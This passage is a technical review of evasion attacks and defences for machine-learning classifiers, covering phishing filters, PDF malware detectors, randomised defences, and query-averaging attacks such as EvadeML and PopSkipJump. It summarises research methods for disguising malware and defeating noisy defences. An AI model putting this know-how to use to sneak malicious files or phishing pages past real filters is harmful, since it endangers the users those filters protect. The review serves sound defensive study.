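So the exponential barrier disappears once the attacker has an accepted example. The attacker must still build an attack that satisfies the rule. After ten queries the attacker knows that a page needs all ten properties of a legitimate page, but a page that steals passwords may be unable to have all ten. The table doesn't show this difficulty because it counts every combination of features as a possible attack.

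### Five datasets and two kinds of attack

Sethi and colleagues tested the argument on five datasets. The first was synthetic, with ten features that all separate the classes. The second had 26 features of mouse movements, used to tell people from bots, and the third was the phishing data, with 46 features. The other two came from handwritten digits, where an attack meant getting an image of one digit accepted as a particular other digit. The attacker knew the range of each feature but saw only whether the classifier accepted or rejected an input. It used the anchor points attack, which starts from one accepted input and searches outwards. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's final inputs that the classifier accepted, averaged over 30 repetitions.

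The experiment compared an ensemble of 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features, with a single linear support vector machine trained to favour using few features. Attack success differed by about 0.01 on average between the two. Even against the ensemble, between 93 and 99.6 per cent of attack inputs succeeded, depending on the dataset.

This is strong evidence about indiscriminate attacks but weak evidence about targeted ones. Evenly distributed weights are meant to hinder a spammer who has a particular message to deliver. The anchor points attack has no message to preserve, so it doesn't test whether they do.

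They also asked whether a defender could notice the attack afterwards. They measured this with adversarial margin density, the share of successful attack inputs on which models trained on different feature subsets disagree. To calculate it, they trained 50 linear models on random halves of the features and counted an input as disputed if between 13 and 37 of them classified it as legitimate. Some models will classify a phishing page as legitimate and others won't if it imitates only some features of a legitimate page. A sudden increase in such pages would warn the defender.

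With the ordinary anchor points attack on the ensemble, 62 per cent of the successful phishing inputs were disputed. Sethi and colleagues then gave the attacker an extra step. The attacker trains 50 models of their own on the answers to the probes, and keeps only the probes on which at least 45 of the 50 agree. This needs no further help from the defender's system. The attack success rate rose to 99.9 per cent on all five datasets, while the density fell:

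| Dataset | Disputed share, ordinary attack | Disputed share, high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Mouse movements | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The average fall is 0.38. For the phishing data, this means that about 81 in every 100 attack inputs were both accepted and undisputed, up from about 37. Sethi and colleagues argue that the ensemble made this possible because its answers depended on all the features, so an attacker could use those answers to work out what a thoroughly legitimate input looks like. They report that an ensemble that randomises its answers does little better once the attacker repeats each query.

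There are two reasons to be cautious about the fall in density. First, the attacker selected inputs using almost the same design as the defender's measure, 50 linear support vector machines on random halves of the features, so it was in effect testing them against a copy of the alarm. Kerckhoffs's principle makes it reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the design, but a different alarm might have caught more. Second, on three of the five datasets, roughly a fifth of the successful inputs were still disputed. That may be enough to raise the alarm, depending on how often legitimate inputs are disputed too.

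### When the attack looks like legitimate data

The same reasoning leads to the paper's claim that a stricter classifier can leave the defender worse off. Take two yes/no features, a legitimate example (1, 1) and a malicious example (0, 0). A loose filter accepts any input with at least one 1, so an attacker can get in with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the attacker uses (1, 0), the defender can retrain the filter to require the second feature, and if the attacker uses (0, 1), the defender can require the first. A stricter filter that accepts only (1, 1) forces the attacker to use (1, 1), and then no rule based on these two features can block the attack without also blocking the legitimate example.

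Kantchelian and colleagues (2013) called this data nullification, because the attack makes the defender's training data useless. To recover, the defender has to find new features and collect new examples, which is slow and expensive. An attacker who picks one of the three inputs at random nullifies the data a third of the time. A strict filter that requires both features accepts only (1, 1), so every successful attack against it nullifies the data.

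Sethi and colleagues tested this by attacking one-class models and ordinary two-class models on three datasets. They could not train a one-class model accurate enough to use on the other datasets, including the phishing data. The undisputed figures in the table below are the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successful inputs on which the 50 models did not disagree.

| Dataset | Model | Accepted, per 100 attack inputs | Accepted and undisputed, per 100 |
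|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | one-class | 56 | 56 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | two-class | 89 | 13 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | one-class | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | two-class | 99 | 71 |
| Mouse movements | one-class | 88 | 88 |
| Mouse movements | two-class | 99 | 85 |

The one-class model never produced a disputed success, as the argument predicts. On the synthetic data with ten features, it also kept out almost all attacks, cutting their success rate from 0.99 to 0.04. The paper criticises the model for the damage after a breach, but adversarial margin density describes only the attacks that succeed, not how many do. With ten features, the one-class model let through 4 undisputed inputs per 100 attacks, against 71 for the two-class model. By the same count, it did worse than the two-class model with two features, and about equally badly on the mouse movements.

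At an attack success rate of 0.04, an attacker without a query limit still succeeds once in every 25 attempts on average. The model therefore only delays the attacker, and the defender may notice the failed attempts in the meantime.

The paper's data leakage measure is harder to interpret. Sethi and colleagues trained another one-class model on the legitimate data and calculated the share of attack inputs that fell inside its boundary. On the ten-feature data, this share was 0.67 for attacks on the one-class model and 0.10 for attacks on the two-class model. They do not explain how one such model could accept two thirds of the attack inputs when the defender's own accepted only 4 per cent. The figures would be consistent if the measure counted only successful attacks.

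In the toy examples, though, every input that passes the strict rule also passes the loose one, so the undetectable attack was already possible under the loose rule. The strict rule blocks the careless attacks that would have given the attacker away. A loose filter helps the defender only if attackers stop at the first input that works, and in the high-confidence attack they don't. Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed model and keeping them for detection.

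In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik found that using fewer features also has severe shortcomings when an attacker is trying to evade the classifier. As the title suggests, one problem is that attackers can substitute one feature for another, for example by replacing a word in the filter's feature set with a synonym outside it.

### Malware has to keep working

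The attacks on the five datasets could choose feature values freely. Malware is a better test because its writers can only make changes that leave the malicious code able to run. PDF files have been a common test case because they can contain scripts and vary widely.

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimated the probability that a PDF file was malicious. Its 202 features included the file's size, author name and creation date, and the number and position of certain keywords. In their mimicry attack, the attacker picks a harmless file and adds content to the malicious one so that it resembles the harmless file in as many features as possible. The attacker repeats this with 30 harmless files and keeps the best result. Even simple versions of the attack sharply lowered PDFrate's scores for malicious files,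 and the defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed worked only when the attack exactly matched the one they had anticipated. In a later thesis, Šrndić concluded that controlling part of the feature set is enough to make malware appear benign.

Adding content is cautious because it leaves the malicious code alone. EvadeML, the program presented in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), goes further by inserting, deleting and swapping parts of a PDF file at random. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does, and discards variants that have lost their malicious behaviour. It also submits variants to the classifier and uses the scores to choose which to alter next. Each generation has 48 variants and an attack runs for at most 20 generations, so attacking one file takes at most about a thousand variants.

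The targets were PDFrate and Hidost, a classifier that looks at how the parts of a file refer to one another. Xu and colleagues report that both were more than 99.7 per cent accurate on ordinary files. Against each classifier, EvadeML found a working disguise for all 500 malicious files. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a later attack that doesn't need the classifiers' scores and instead estimates how close a variant is to success from more limited feedback. The paper reports a 100 per cent evasion rate against the same two classifiers, and better results than attacks that use scores.

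Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) corrected one of these figures in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. When they repeated the EvadeML experiment, they found a bug that had made the program evaluate the wrong feature values. After they fixed it, the early version of Hidost, which they call SL2013, resisted the attack for 16 per cent of files instead of none. That is still a poor result for a classifier with 6,087 features.

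Tong and colleagues also tested the newer version of Hidost and two imitations of PDFrate. The imitations used the 135 features that PDFrate's developers had documented. One of them used the measured values, such as how often a keyword occurs, and the other recorded only whether each value was zero. The original classifiers resisted EvadeML for the following shares of 100 malicious test files:

| Classifier | Number of features | Files that resisted, per cent |
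|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16 |
| Hidost, newer version | 961 | 2 |
| PDFrate imitation, measured values | 135 | 2 |
| PDFrate imitation, yes/no values | 135 | 100 |

The number of features doesn't decide the outcome. Two imitations of PDFrate used the same 135 features, but the one with yes/no values withstood every attack while the other failed almost completely. Tong and colleagues found this very surprising. One plausible reason is that yes/no values rule out many small adjustments. An attacker can easily change how often a keyword occurs, but may be unable to remove it altogether.

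### Features that malware cannot give up

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would destroy the file's malicious function. SL2013's features are paths through a file's structure, and one conserved feature is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the document. Their automatic method for finding conserved features identified 8 of the 6,087 features in SL2013, 7 of the 961 in Hidost and 4 of the 135 in the yes/no version of PDFrate.

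Ordinary training doesn't pick out the conserved features. Some of the best statistical signs of malware exist only because attackers are lazy. A missing author name, for example, is a good clue, but an attacker can fill one in. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and EvadeML defeated it easily. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML for all 100 test files.

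So eight well-chosen features resisted evasion better than 6,087, but they were much less accurate on ordinary files. A classifier that rejects every PDF containing JavaScript also resists EvadeML, and it wrongly rejects 4 per cent of harmless files and misses 14 per cent of malicious ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the eight conserved features still missed 11 per cent of malicious files. Many harmless files contain the same structures, so a path can be necessary for an attack without being evidence of one.

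Tong and colleagues therefore used conserved features in training instead of relying on them alone. They ran an attack on the malicious training files, added the disguised versions to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. For speed, the attack could work directly on feature values. Starting from a malicious file with features *x*ₘ, it looked for values *x* that minimise

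*f*(*x*) + λ‖*x* − *x*ₘ‖²,

where *f* is the classifier's score for maliciousness, the second term is the cost of the changes, and λ sets how much that cost matters. In one version the attack could change any feature. In another, the conserved features had to keep their original values. They compared both with retraining on the files that EvadeML itself produced.

| Classifier | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained with all features free | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
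|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost, newer version | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFrate imitation, yes/no values | not needed | 100 | 100 |

The figures are again percentages of test files that resisted EvadeML. For the two classifiers that look at file structure, training against an attacker who can change anything left large gaps in robustness. Some of that training goes to disguises that no working file could have. Holding a few features constant during training closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed high, with some loss at very low false-alarm rates.

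Data nullification requires a malicious input that matches legitimate ones in every feature and still does its job. If the features include something that the attack needs and legitimate inputs usually lack, no such input exists, however many queries the attacker makes. This is the best reply in this literature to the claim that an attacker can eventually imitate everything, but such features are hard to find. A phishing page, for instance, needs some way to collect a password, and so does every legitimate login page.

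Conserved features can also fail because the program that measures them overlooks a script that is still in the file. In a reverse mimicry attack, the attacker starts with a harmless PDF and inserts a malicious script. Some of these files got past the classifiers that used only conserved features, because the script sat on a path that SL2013 and Hidost did not use as a feature. Tong and colleagues designed another attack, which exploits a PDF rule that lets names be spelled in numerical codes. A PDF reader treats the coded version of "JavaScript" as the same word, but the imitation of PDFrate did not recognise it. The classifier restricted to PDFrate's four conserved features caught none of these files.

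The classifiers retrained with conserved features held up better. The one based on PDFrate still caught 98 per cent of the files with coded names, even though the attack had defeated the conserved features, because it also used the other features. Spreading the decision over many features therefore helped against this targeted attack. Combining those features with the conserved ones matters, since the original SL2013 also spread its decision over many features but stopped only 16 per cent of EvadeML's attempts.

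None of these results guarantees that a classifier will withstand unlimited queries. EvadeML stopped after 20 generations in the main tests. Tong and colleagues also ran it for longer against the version of SL2013 retrained on EvadeML's files, and it did hardly any better. But resistance to a longer run of the same attack is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand a persistent attacker, who can also change methods. Tong and colleagues tested a second attack, MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features to malicious files until a classifier accepts them. Most of the classifiers retrained on EvadeML's files caught none of MalGAN's output, while those retrained with fixed conserved features caught all of it. MalGAN produced lists of features, not PDF files, though adding the corresponding parts to a file should be possible.

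## Can an attacker cancel random answers by asking again?

Randomised defences make a filter's answers unreliable, whereas feature spreading leaves them reliable but makes the attacker do more work with them. An attacker who probes a randomised filter gets a false picture of its boundary, but can respond by sending the same query several times. How well this works depends on how strong the randomness is and whether a repeated query gets a fresh random draw.

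### Ways to randomise an answer

A defender can make the verdict random. Sethi and colleagues tested a filter that accepts an input with a probability equal to the share of models in a 50-model ensemble that vote to accept it. The verdict on an input varies most when the models are divided and hardly at all when they agree.

The defender can also pick the classifier at random. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, divided the features into random subsets, trained one classifier on each, and switched between them. According to *Predictive Moving Target Defense*, this kind of "moving target" defence aims to limit how much attackers can learn about the defender's strategy. Colbaugh and colleagues present a theorem that switching uniformly at random is the best schedule if the attacker adapts well or if all the classifiers are equally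 good. According to Sethi and colleagues, later work proved that uniform switching is best against targeted attacks, but that not randomising is best against indiscriminate ones.

The defender also has to decide how often to switch classifiers. A filter that keeps the same classifier for a day is fixed for that day, and an attacker can learn a linear classifier with 46 features in about 460 queries. Switching at every query avoids this, but it lets the attacker request any number of independent draws for the same page.

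Filters that return confidence scores can add a small random amount to each score. This can leave the verdicts almost unchanged and still disrupt attacks that depend on small differences between scores.

### The early case for randomisation

Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), gave a formal argument for choosing the decision boundary at random. In their example, a spammer gains 5 if a message gets through, but loses 3 by changing it enough to pass the nearer of two possible boundaries, or 6 by changing it enough to pass both. A spammer who knows that the nearer boundary is in use makes the smaller change and has a net gain of 2. If each boundary is equally likely, the smaller change brings an expected gain of only 2.5 for a loss of 3, and the larger one loses more than the message is worth. The spammer therefore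 leaves the message as it is, even when the smaller change would have worked.

They tested the idea on SpamAssassin by calculating 100 sets of weights for its 619 rules. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower the score from any rule, but incurred a penalty equal to the reduction. If the spammer also knew which set was in use, the filter missed 19.55 per cent of spam on average. If the spammer knew only that all sets were equally likely, it missed 11.21 per cent. It missed 0.97 per cent when the spammer changed nothing.

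The spammer in this experiment had only one move and couldn't test a message first. Suppose instead that the filter in the two-boundary example draws a new boundary for every message, and the spammer can send the cheaper version twice. The chance that at least one copy gets through is three quarters, so the expected gain rises to 3.75, which is more than the change's cost of 3.

### What it costs to average out the noise

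Suppose a filter gives its more common verdict on a page with probability *p*, and each query gets an independent draw. The attacker sends the page *k* times and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*k*(*p* − 1/2)²). To bring this down to δ, the attacker needs no more than about

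*k* = ln(1/δ)/(2(*p* − 1/2)²)

repeats. For an error of 1 per cent, that is 26 repeats at *p* = 0.8 and about 920 at *p* = 0.55. The bound is generous, and an exact calculation gives 13 repeats at *p* = 0.8 and about 540 at *p* = 0.55.

The noise multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs but does not remove the signal. An attacker can learn the linear filter with 46 features from about 460 truthful answers. If the filter reverses a fifth of its verdicts at random, the attacker needs an error probability of at most 0.01/460 on each answer to have a 99 per cent chance of getting all 460 right. The formula then gives 60 repeats per answer, or 27,600 queries in total. Simple repetition is therefore wasteful, since the theoretical minimum for the same filter is about 1,600 queries.

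When the filter picks its verdict at random in proportion to its models' votes, *p* approaches 1/2 near the boundary, where the models are evenly divided. Because the formula squares the gap between *p* and 1/2, each halving of that gap quadruples the number of repeats. An attacker who has to locate the boundary precisely therefore needs far more queries than one who only needs a point well inside the accepting region. This is another reason why randomness hinders targeted attacks more than indiscriminate ones.

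Repeated answers can even reveal something that a fixed filter would hide. In a toy problem from Sethi and colleagues, one filter picks half of the features at random for each query and accepts the input only if all of those are 1. With ten features, a random probe passes 1 time in 32. An input with ten ones always passes, one with nine passes half the time, one with eight passes 2 times in 9, and one with seven passes 1 time in 12. An attacker who sends an input a few hundred times can therefore tell how close it is to the legitimate example and whether the latest change helped. A fixed rule that required all ten features to be 1 would reject the last three inputs every time, so the attacker couldn't tell which was closest.

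Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) point out in *PopSkipJump* that an attacker can recover the hidden probabilities at any input, to any precision, by repeating the query. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 repeats are enough to estimate a randomised ensemble's vote share to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. By contrast, a fixed ensemble that returns only "accept" or "reject" gives the same answer whether 60 or 99 per cent of its models accept the page.

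### Five repeats and a unanimous answer

Sethi and colleagues again used the anchor points attack on their five datasets, this time to test the filter that picks its verdict at random, with probabilities proportional to the vote. They first tested a naive attacker who treated every answer as reliable. Some of the points this attacker kept while exploring had been accepted only by luck, and the attack inputs built from them often failed. The attack success rate fell by 22.9 per cent on average. The attack had succeeded about 97 per cent of the time against the ensemble without randomness, so the naive attacker still got roughly three quarters of its inputs accepted.

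In the second test, the attacker knew about the randomness, sent every exploratory point five times and treated it as accepted only if all five answers agreed. The success rate rose by 16.7 per cent, which left it 5.1 per cent below the rate against the ensemble without randomness. (Subtracting 16.7 from 22.9 gives 6.2, so these averages probably don't all use the same baseline.)

Five repeats are too few to settle the majority verdict on a doubtful point, but this attacker doesn't need a verdict on every point and can keep only those that pass all five times. A point that the filter accepts with probability *p* = 0.5 has only a 3 per cent chance of doing so. The chance is 33 per cent at *p* = 0.8 and 95 per cent at *p* = 0.99. If the attacker starts with equal numbers of points at 0.8 and 0.99, almost three quarters of those kept are at 0.99. The attacker can also stop testing a point at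 its first rejection, so a point at *p* = 0.5 uses only about two queries on average.

The surviving points are the ones the defender's models agree on, so the resulting attacks are also less likely to stand out. The attacker had to train 50 models to find such points against the fixed ensemble, but only had to repeat queries against the randomised one.

The experiment shows that this kind of randomness is weak against indiscriminate attacks. It gives less evidence about a phisher who has to deliver one particular page, because that phisher cannot discard the page when the answers for it vary.

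### Retrying until one attempt succeeds

An attacker who needs a page to get in only once doesn't have to work out the majority verdict and can just resubmit the page until the filter accepts it. If the filter rejects the page with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in *N* attempts is 1 − *p*^*N*. A page with *p* = 0.8 has a 67 per cent chance of getting in within five attempts. A page with *p* = 0.99 has a 63 per cent chance within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 500. A filter that always followed the majority of its models would reject both pages every time.

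Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), borrowing the term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They compare a randomised classifier with a fixed-seed version, which draws its random numbers once and reuses them for every query. On a single attempt, both versions have the same expected accuracy. If the randomised version classifies an input correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it does so *N* times in a row is *p*^*N*, which falls with every attempt unless *p* is 1. The fixed-seed version gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker.

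This advantage holds on average, but not for every input. If the fixed seed gives the wrong answer for an input, it will give that wrong answer every time, whereas the randomised version may get the same input right most of the time.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies several copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. They tested only resubmission, not the certified guarantees that smoothing can also support. They ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, then grouped the results to simulate votes of different sizes. When the attacker could keep resubmitting the image, the randomised version was less accurate than the fixed-seed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original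 smoothing research.

They then tested whether the randomness had been providing the protection by running a white-box attack on fixed-seed versions of three defences. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise to an image and then moves it towards more typical images, the results were nearly identical.

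The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and any changes an attacker has made. The original version classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 67 per cent when the noise pattern was fixed. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and three patterns matched the original. Most of DiffPure's protection therefore came from cleaning up the image, though changing the noise also made this attack less effective.

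A fixed seed only stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same input. Suppose a fixed-seed filter wrongly accepts 1 per cent of malicious pages, and its errors on different pages are independent. An attacker with 100 different pages then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, the same as an attacker who sends a single page 100 times to the randomised filter. Once a page gets past the fixed-seed filter, the attacker can also rely on it until the defender changes the seed.

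### Noise in the scores

Randomisation works best against attacks that depend on tiny differences between scores. Many black-box attacks on image classifiers estimate a slope, which is how quickly the score changes as a feature changes. They get one score with the feature raised by a small step *h* and another with it lowered by *h* from its original value, then divide the difference between the two scores by 2*h*.

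Even a little noise can hide that difference. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the step is 0.0001, so the two scores differ by 0.0002. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each score, the noise in the difference is about seven times the true difference. Averaging *k* repeats divides the noise only by √*k*, so the attacker needs about 5,000 repeats of each query to reduce the noise to a tenth of the true difference.

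Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of noise on image classifiers in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.001 blocked ZOO, a black-box attack. ZOO did no better when it averaged up to 100 samples and ran for twice as many steps, though a white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging. Another black-box attack succeeded on all 100 photographs without noise, on 73 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.01, and on 2 per cent with 0.1. Noise at the 0.01 level did not affect the models' ordinary accuracy.

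Khan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the logarithm that these attacks apply to the scores. The average of the logarithms of noisy scores differs from the logarithm of the true score, however many scores are averaged. But if an attacker averages the scores first and then takes the logarithm, this difference disappears as the number of repeats grows. The experiments therefore show that 100 samples were too few for these attacks, but not that the noise is impossible to remove.

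An attacker can also take larger steps. In the example above, a step of 0.001 instead of 0.0001 makes the difference between the scores ten times larger and reduces the number of repeats from 5,000 to 50. The step can't be too large, because the slope changes further from the starting point. The attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. Noise that is too small to affect accuracy rarely changes a label, except when the top two scores are almost equal.

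In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the values that one layer of the neural network passes to the next. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the chance of misleading an attacker rises with the ratio of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's trial changes, and eventually levels off. When the attacker did not average repeated answers, the defence raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 0 to 69.1 per cent against 10,000 queries of the Square attack. It lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point.

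They then let the attacker average ten answers for each image it tried. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, still classified correctly under three attacks that use scores.

| Attack | No repeats, 1,000 queries | Ten repeats, 1,000 queries | Ten repeats, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 54.5 | 37.3 | 21.1 |
| SignHunt | 35.1 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
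| NES | 91.8 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Averaging made Square and SignHunt much stronger, even when the total number of queries stayed the same and the attacker could try only a tenth as many changes. Sending more queries instead helped much less. In a separate test with slightly more accurate settings, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries without repeats lowered accuracy under SignHunt only from 32.5 to 30.6 per cent.

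Averaging barely helped NES, an attack that estimates slopes. Without the defence, 10,000 NES queries reduced the network's accuracy to 21.7 per cent, so the noise did protect against this attack at this number of queries. But an attacker can use Square instead, which was far more effective.

Newer results follow the same pattern. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies a model's raw scores by a random factor, and compares it with three earlier noise defences. The attacker used Square on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged five or ten answers at each step. Its success rate reached almost 80 per cent against one earlier defence and 70 per cent against the other two, while the new defence reduced the attacker's success by roughly 45 per cent or more. A wider range of random factors gave more protection because the attacker needed more repeats to estimate the true scores.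 *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, in white-box tests of another random defence, accuracy fell each time the attacker averaged more samples.

### Attacks that adapt to the noise

Repeating every query the same number of times and averaging the answers is inefficient because some answers are noisier than others and some matter more to the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed PopSkipJump to use queries only where they are needed. It modifies HopSkipJump, a 2019 attack that uses only the model's output labels and tries to find the smallest change that gets a particular image misclassified.

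HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It uses a binary search between this image and the original to find an image on the decision boundary, then sends the classifier many slightly altered versions of that boundary image. It averages the alterations, weighted by the labels they receive, to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class. It steps in that direction, searches for the boundary again, and repeats to get closer to the original image.

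A single wrong label can ruin the binary search, so PopSkipJump replaces the search with a statistical model of how the probability of the correct label changes along the line between the two images. The model has three unknowns: the position of the boundary, how abruptly the probability changes there, and the level of background noise. The attack chooses each query to reveal as much as possible about these unknowns and updates its estimates after each answer. It stops when another ten or so queries would save fewer than that in the next stage.

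The same estimates determine how many altered images the attack needs to find the right direction. If the boundary is sharp and the classifier reverses a share ε of its labels, this number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.2, it is 2.8 times the number needed without noise. Repeating every query until its majority label was 99 per cent certain would instead multiply the number of queries by 13 to 26. The attack needs fewer queries because it already averages over many different images, so it doesn't need to know the correct label for any one of them.

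Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and replaced some of the classifier's labels with random ones. Each cell in the table gives the median size of the change an attack needed, followed by the median number of queries it used. A smaller change means a better attack.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three answers | PopSkipJump |
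|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006; 12,844 | 0.005; 38,532 | 0.006; 14,270 |
| 5 per cent | 0.022; 13,333 | 0.007; 42,009 | 0.006; 17,856 |
| 10 per cent | 0.036; 13,108 | 0.013; 40,813 | 0.006; 17,931 |

Replacing 5 per cent of labels made HopSkipJump need changes almost four times as large. Asking three times and taking the majority answer helped, but it tripled the number of queries and did not restore the attack's original quality at 10 per cent noise. PopSkipJump kept the original quality at both noise levels and used only about a quarter more queries than it did without noise.

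They also attacked defences that others had proposed, including adding random noise to the input, randomly cropping and resizing images, and randomly switching off parts of the network. Against these defences, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found with no defence in place. The researchers concluded that the defences offered "almost no extra robustness" against attacks that use only labels. Because this attack has to stay close to one image, the result covers the targeted case that the 2018 experiment left open.

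PopSkipJump could need a million queries for one image at the highest noise levels, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that the feasibility of such attacks depends greatly on the noise. They also measured how far an image had to move before its majority label changed. An image moved exactly that far would still get the correct label about half the time, so an attacker who wants it misclassified reliably has to move it further.

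### Noise that stays the same

A defender can prevent averaging by always giving the same answer to the same input, for example by calculating the noise from the input with a pseudorandom function. Sending the same input a thousand times then reveals no more than sending it once.

The attacker can get new noise by changing something that hardly affects the verdict. If a filter has ten yes/no features with almost no influence, the attacker can combine them in 1,024 ways, and each combination gets its own draw. That is more than the 920 repeats needed at *p* = 0.55. The defender could give similar pages the same noise, but then each error would cover the whole group, and an attacker who found an error could use any page in it.

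Databases of personal information face a similar problem. Diffix, a system that lets analysts ask statistical questions about such a database, adds "sticky noise" to its answers, which stays the same when someone repeats a question. In 2019 Gadotti and colleagues showed that part of this noise depended on which people a question matched, so it could reveal whether a particular person was among them. The researchers obtained fresh noise by adding conditions that didn't change who matched, and they inferred private attributes in real datasets with over 90 per cent accuracy.

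Dinur and Nissim had proved a more general limit in 2003. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1. The system may distort each answer by up to *E*, using any method. An attacker who asks about every possible group can look for a candidate database that fits all the answers to within *E*. Any such candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

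To see why, take the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose candidate bit is 0. The true count for this group is its full size, and the candidate's count is zero. Both are within *E* of the same reported answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to people whose true bit is 0 but whose candidate bit is 1. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96 per cent of the bits right.

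The proof never uses a repeated question, so fixed noise is no safer than fresh noise. Asking about every group takes 2^*n* questions, which is impossible for a large database. But Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that works when the errors are small compared with √*n*.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a filter, which returns verdicts instead of counts. But in both cases the answers to different queries are related, and an attacker can combine them. An attacker who trains a copy of a filter on its answers can treat fixed, scattered errors as mislabelled training examples. If most answers near a page are correct, the copy can learn the general rule despite the errors.

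Errors that follow a pattern are harder to remove. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes changing a model's scores consistently, so that an attacker who follows them heads in the wrong direction. Averaging removes random variation, but here it only gives a more precise estimate of the altered score. The defence remained effective against averaging and against PendulumAttack, a 2026 attack designed to detect and exploit patterns in a defence.

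An attacker who uses only labels can avoid misleading scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defence, AAA, which also changes scores to mislead attackers but keeps the predicted class the same. Under SignFlip, which uses only labels, the network VGG19 classified 5.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly with AAA and 6.4 per cent without it. Random noise in the input raised accuracy to 86 per cent, though the attacker in that test did not average the answers. To mislead a label-only attacker consistently, the defender would have to return wrong labels, which legitimate users who sent the same inputs would also receive.

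## Does randomness help when the attacker knows the defence?

A black-box attacker has to query the real system repeatedly to average out a defender's randomness, but a white-box attacker can run their own copy of the whole defence as often as necessary. The only thing the white-box attacker doesn't know is the real system's next random draw. The best argument that this secrecy protects the defender comes from game theory.

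### Two filters and a coin toss

Suppose a company has two phishing filters. Filter A judges a page's web address and filter B judges its text. An attacker has one page that gets past only A and another that gets past only B, and no malicious page gets past both. If the company always uses A, an attacker who knows this sends the first page and always succeeds. If the company uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the first page succeeds with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. The attacker sends whichever page has the better chance, so the company does best with *p* = 1/2, which limits the attacker to one success in two attempts on average. With *n* filters and a different page that gets past each one, choosing a filter uniformly at random limits the attacker to one success in *n* attempts on average.

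The limit holds only for a single attempt. If the company tosses the coin again for every page, the attacker has a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in two attempts and a 97 per cent chance in five. Tossing the coin once and keeping the result is even worse here, because the attacker can send both pages and one is certain to get in.

The argument also fails if some page gets past both filters, because the attacker can send that page and succeed whichever filter the coin picks. The company could instead run both filters and accept only the pages that pass both. This blocks the attacker's two pages every time, but also blocks every legitimate page that either filter wrongly rejects. Randomising makes more sense when the defender can't reject an input on which the models disagree, for example when a program has to name the object in a picture.

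### How different do the classifiers have to be?

Real classifiers overlap more than the two invented filters do. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analysed the general case of two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. A targeted attacker finds an input that fools the first classifier. If the defender happens to use that classifier, the attack succeeds. If the defender uses the other one, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ, because the two classifiers agree that often. The attacker's chance of success is then

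*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + *p*Δ.

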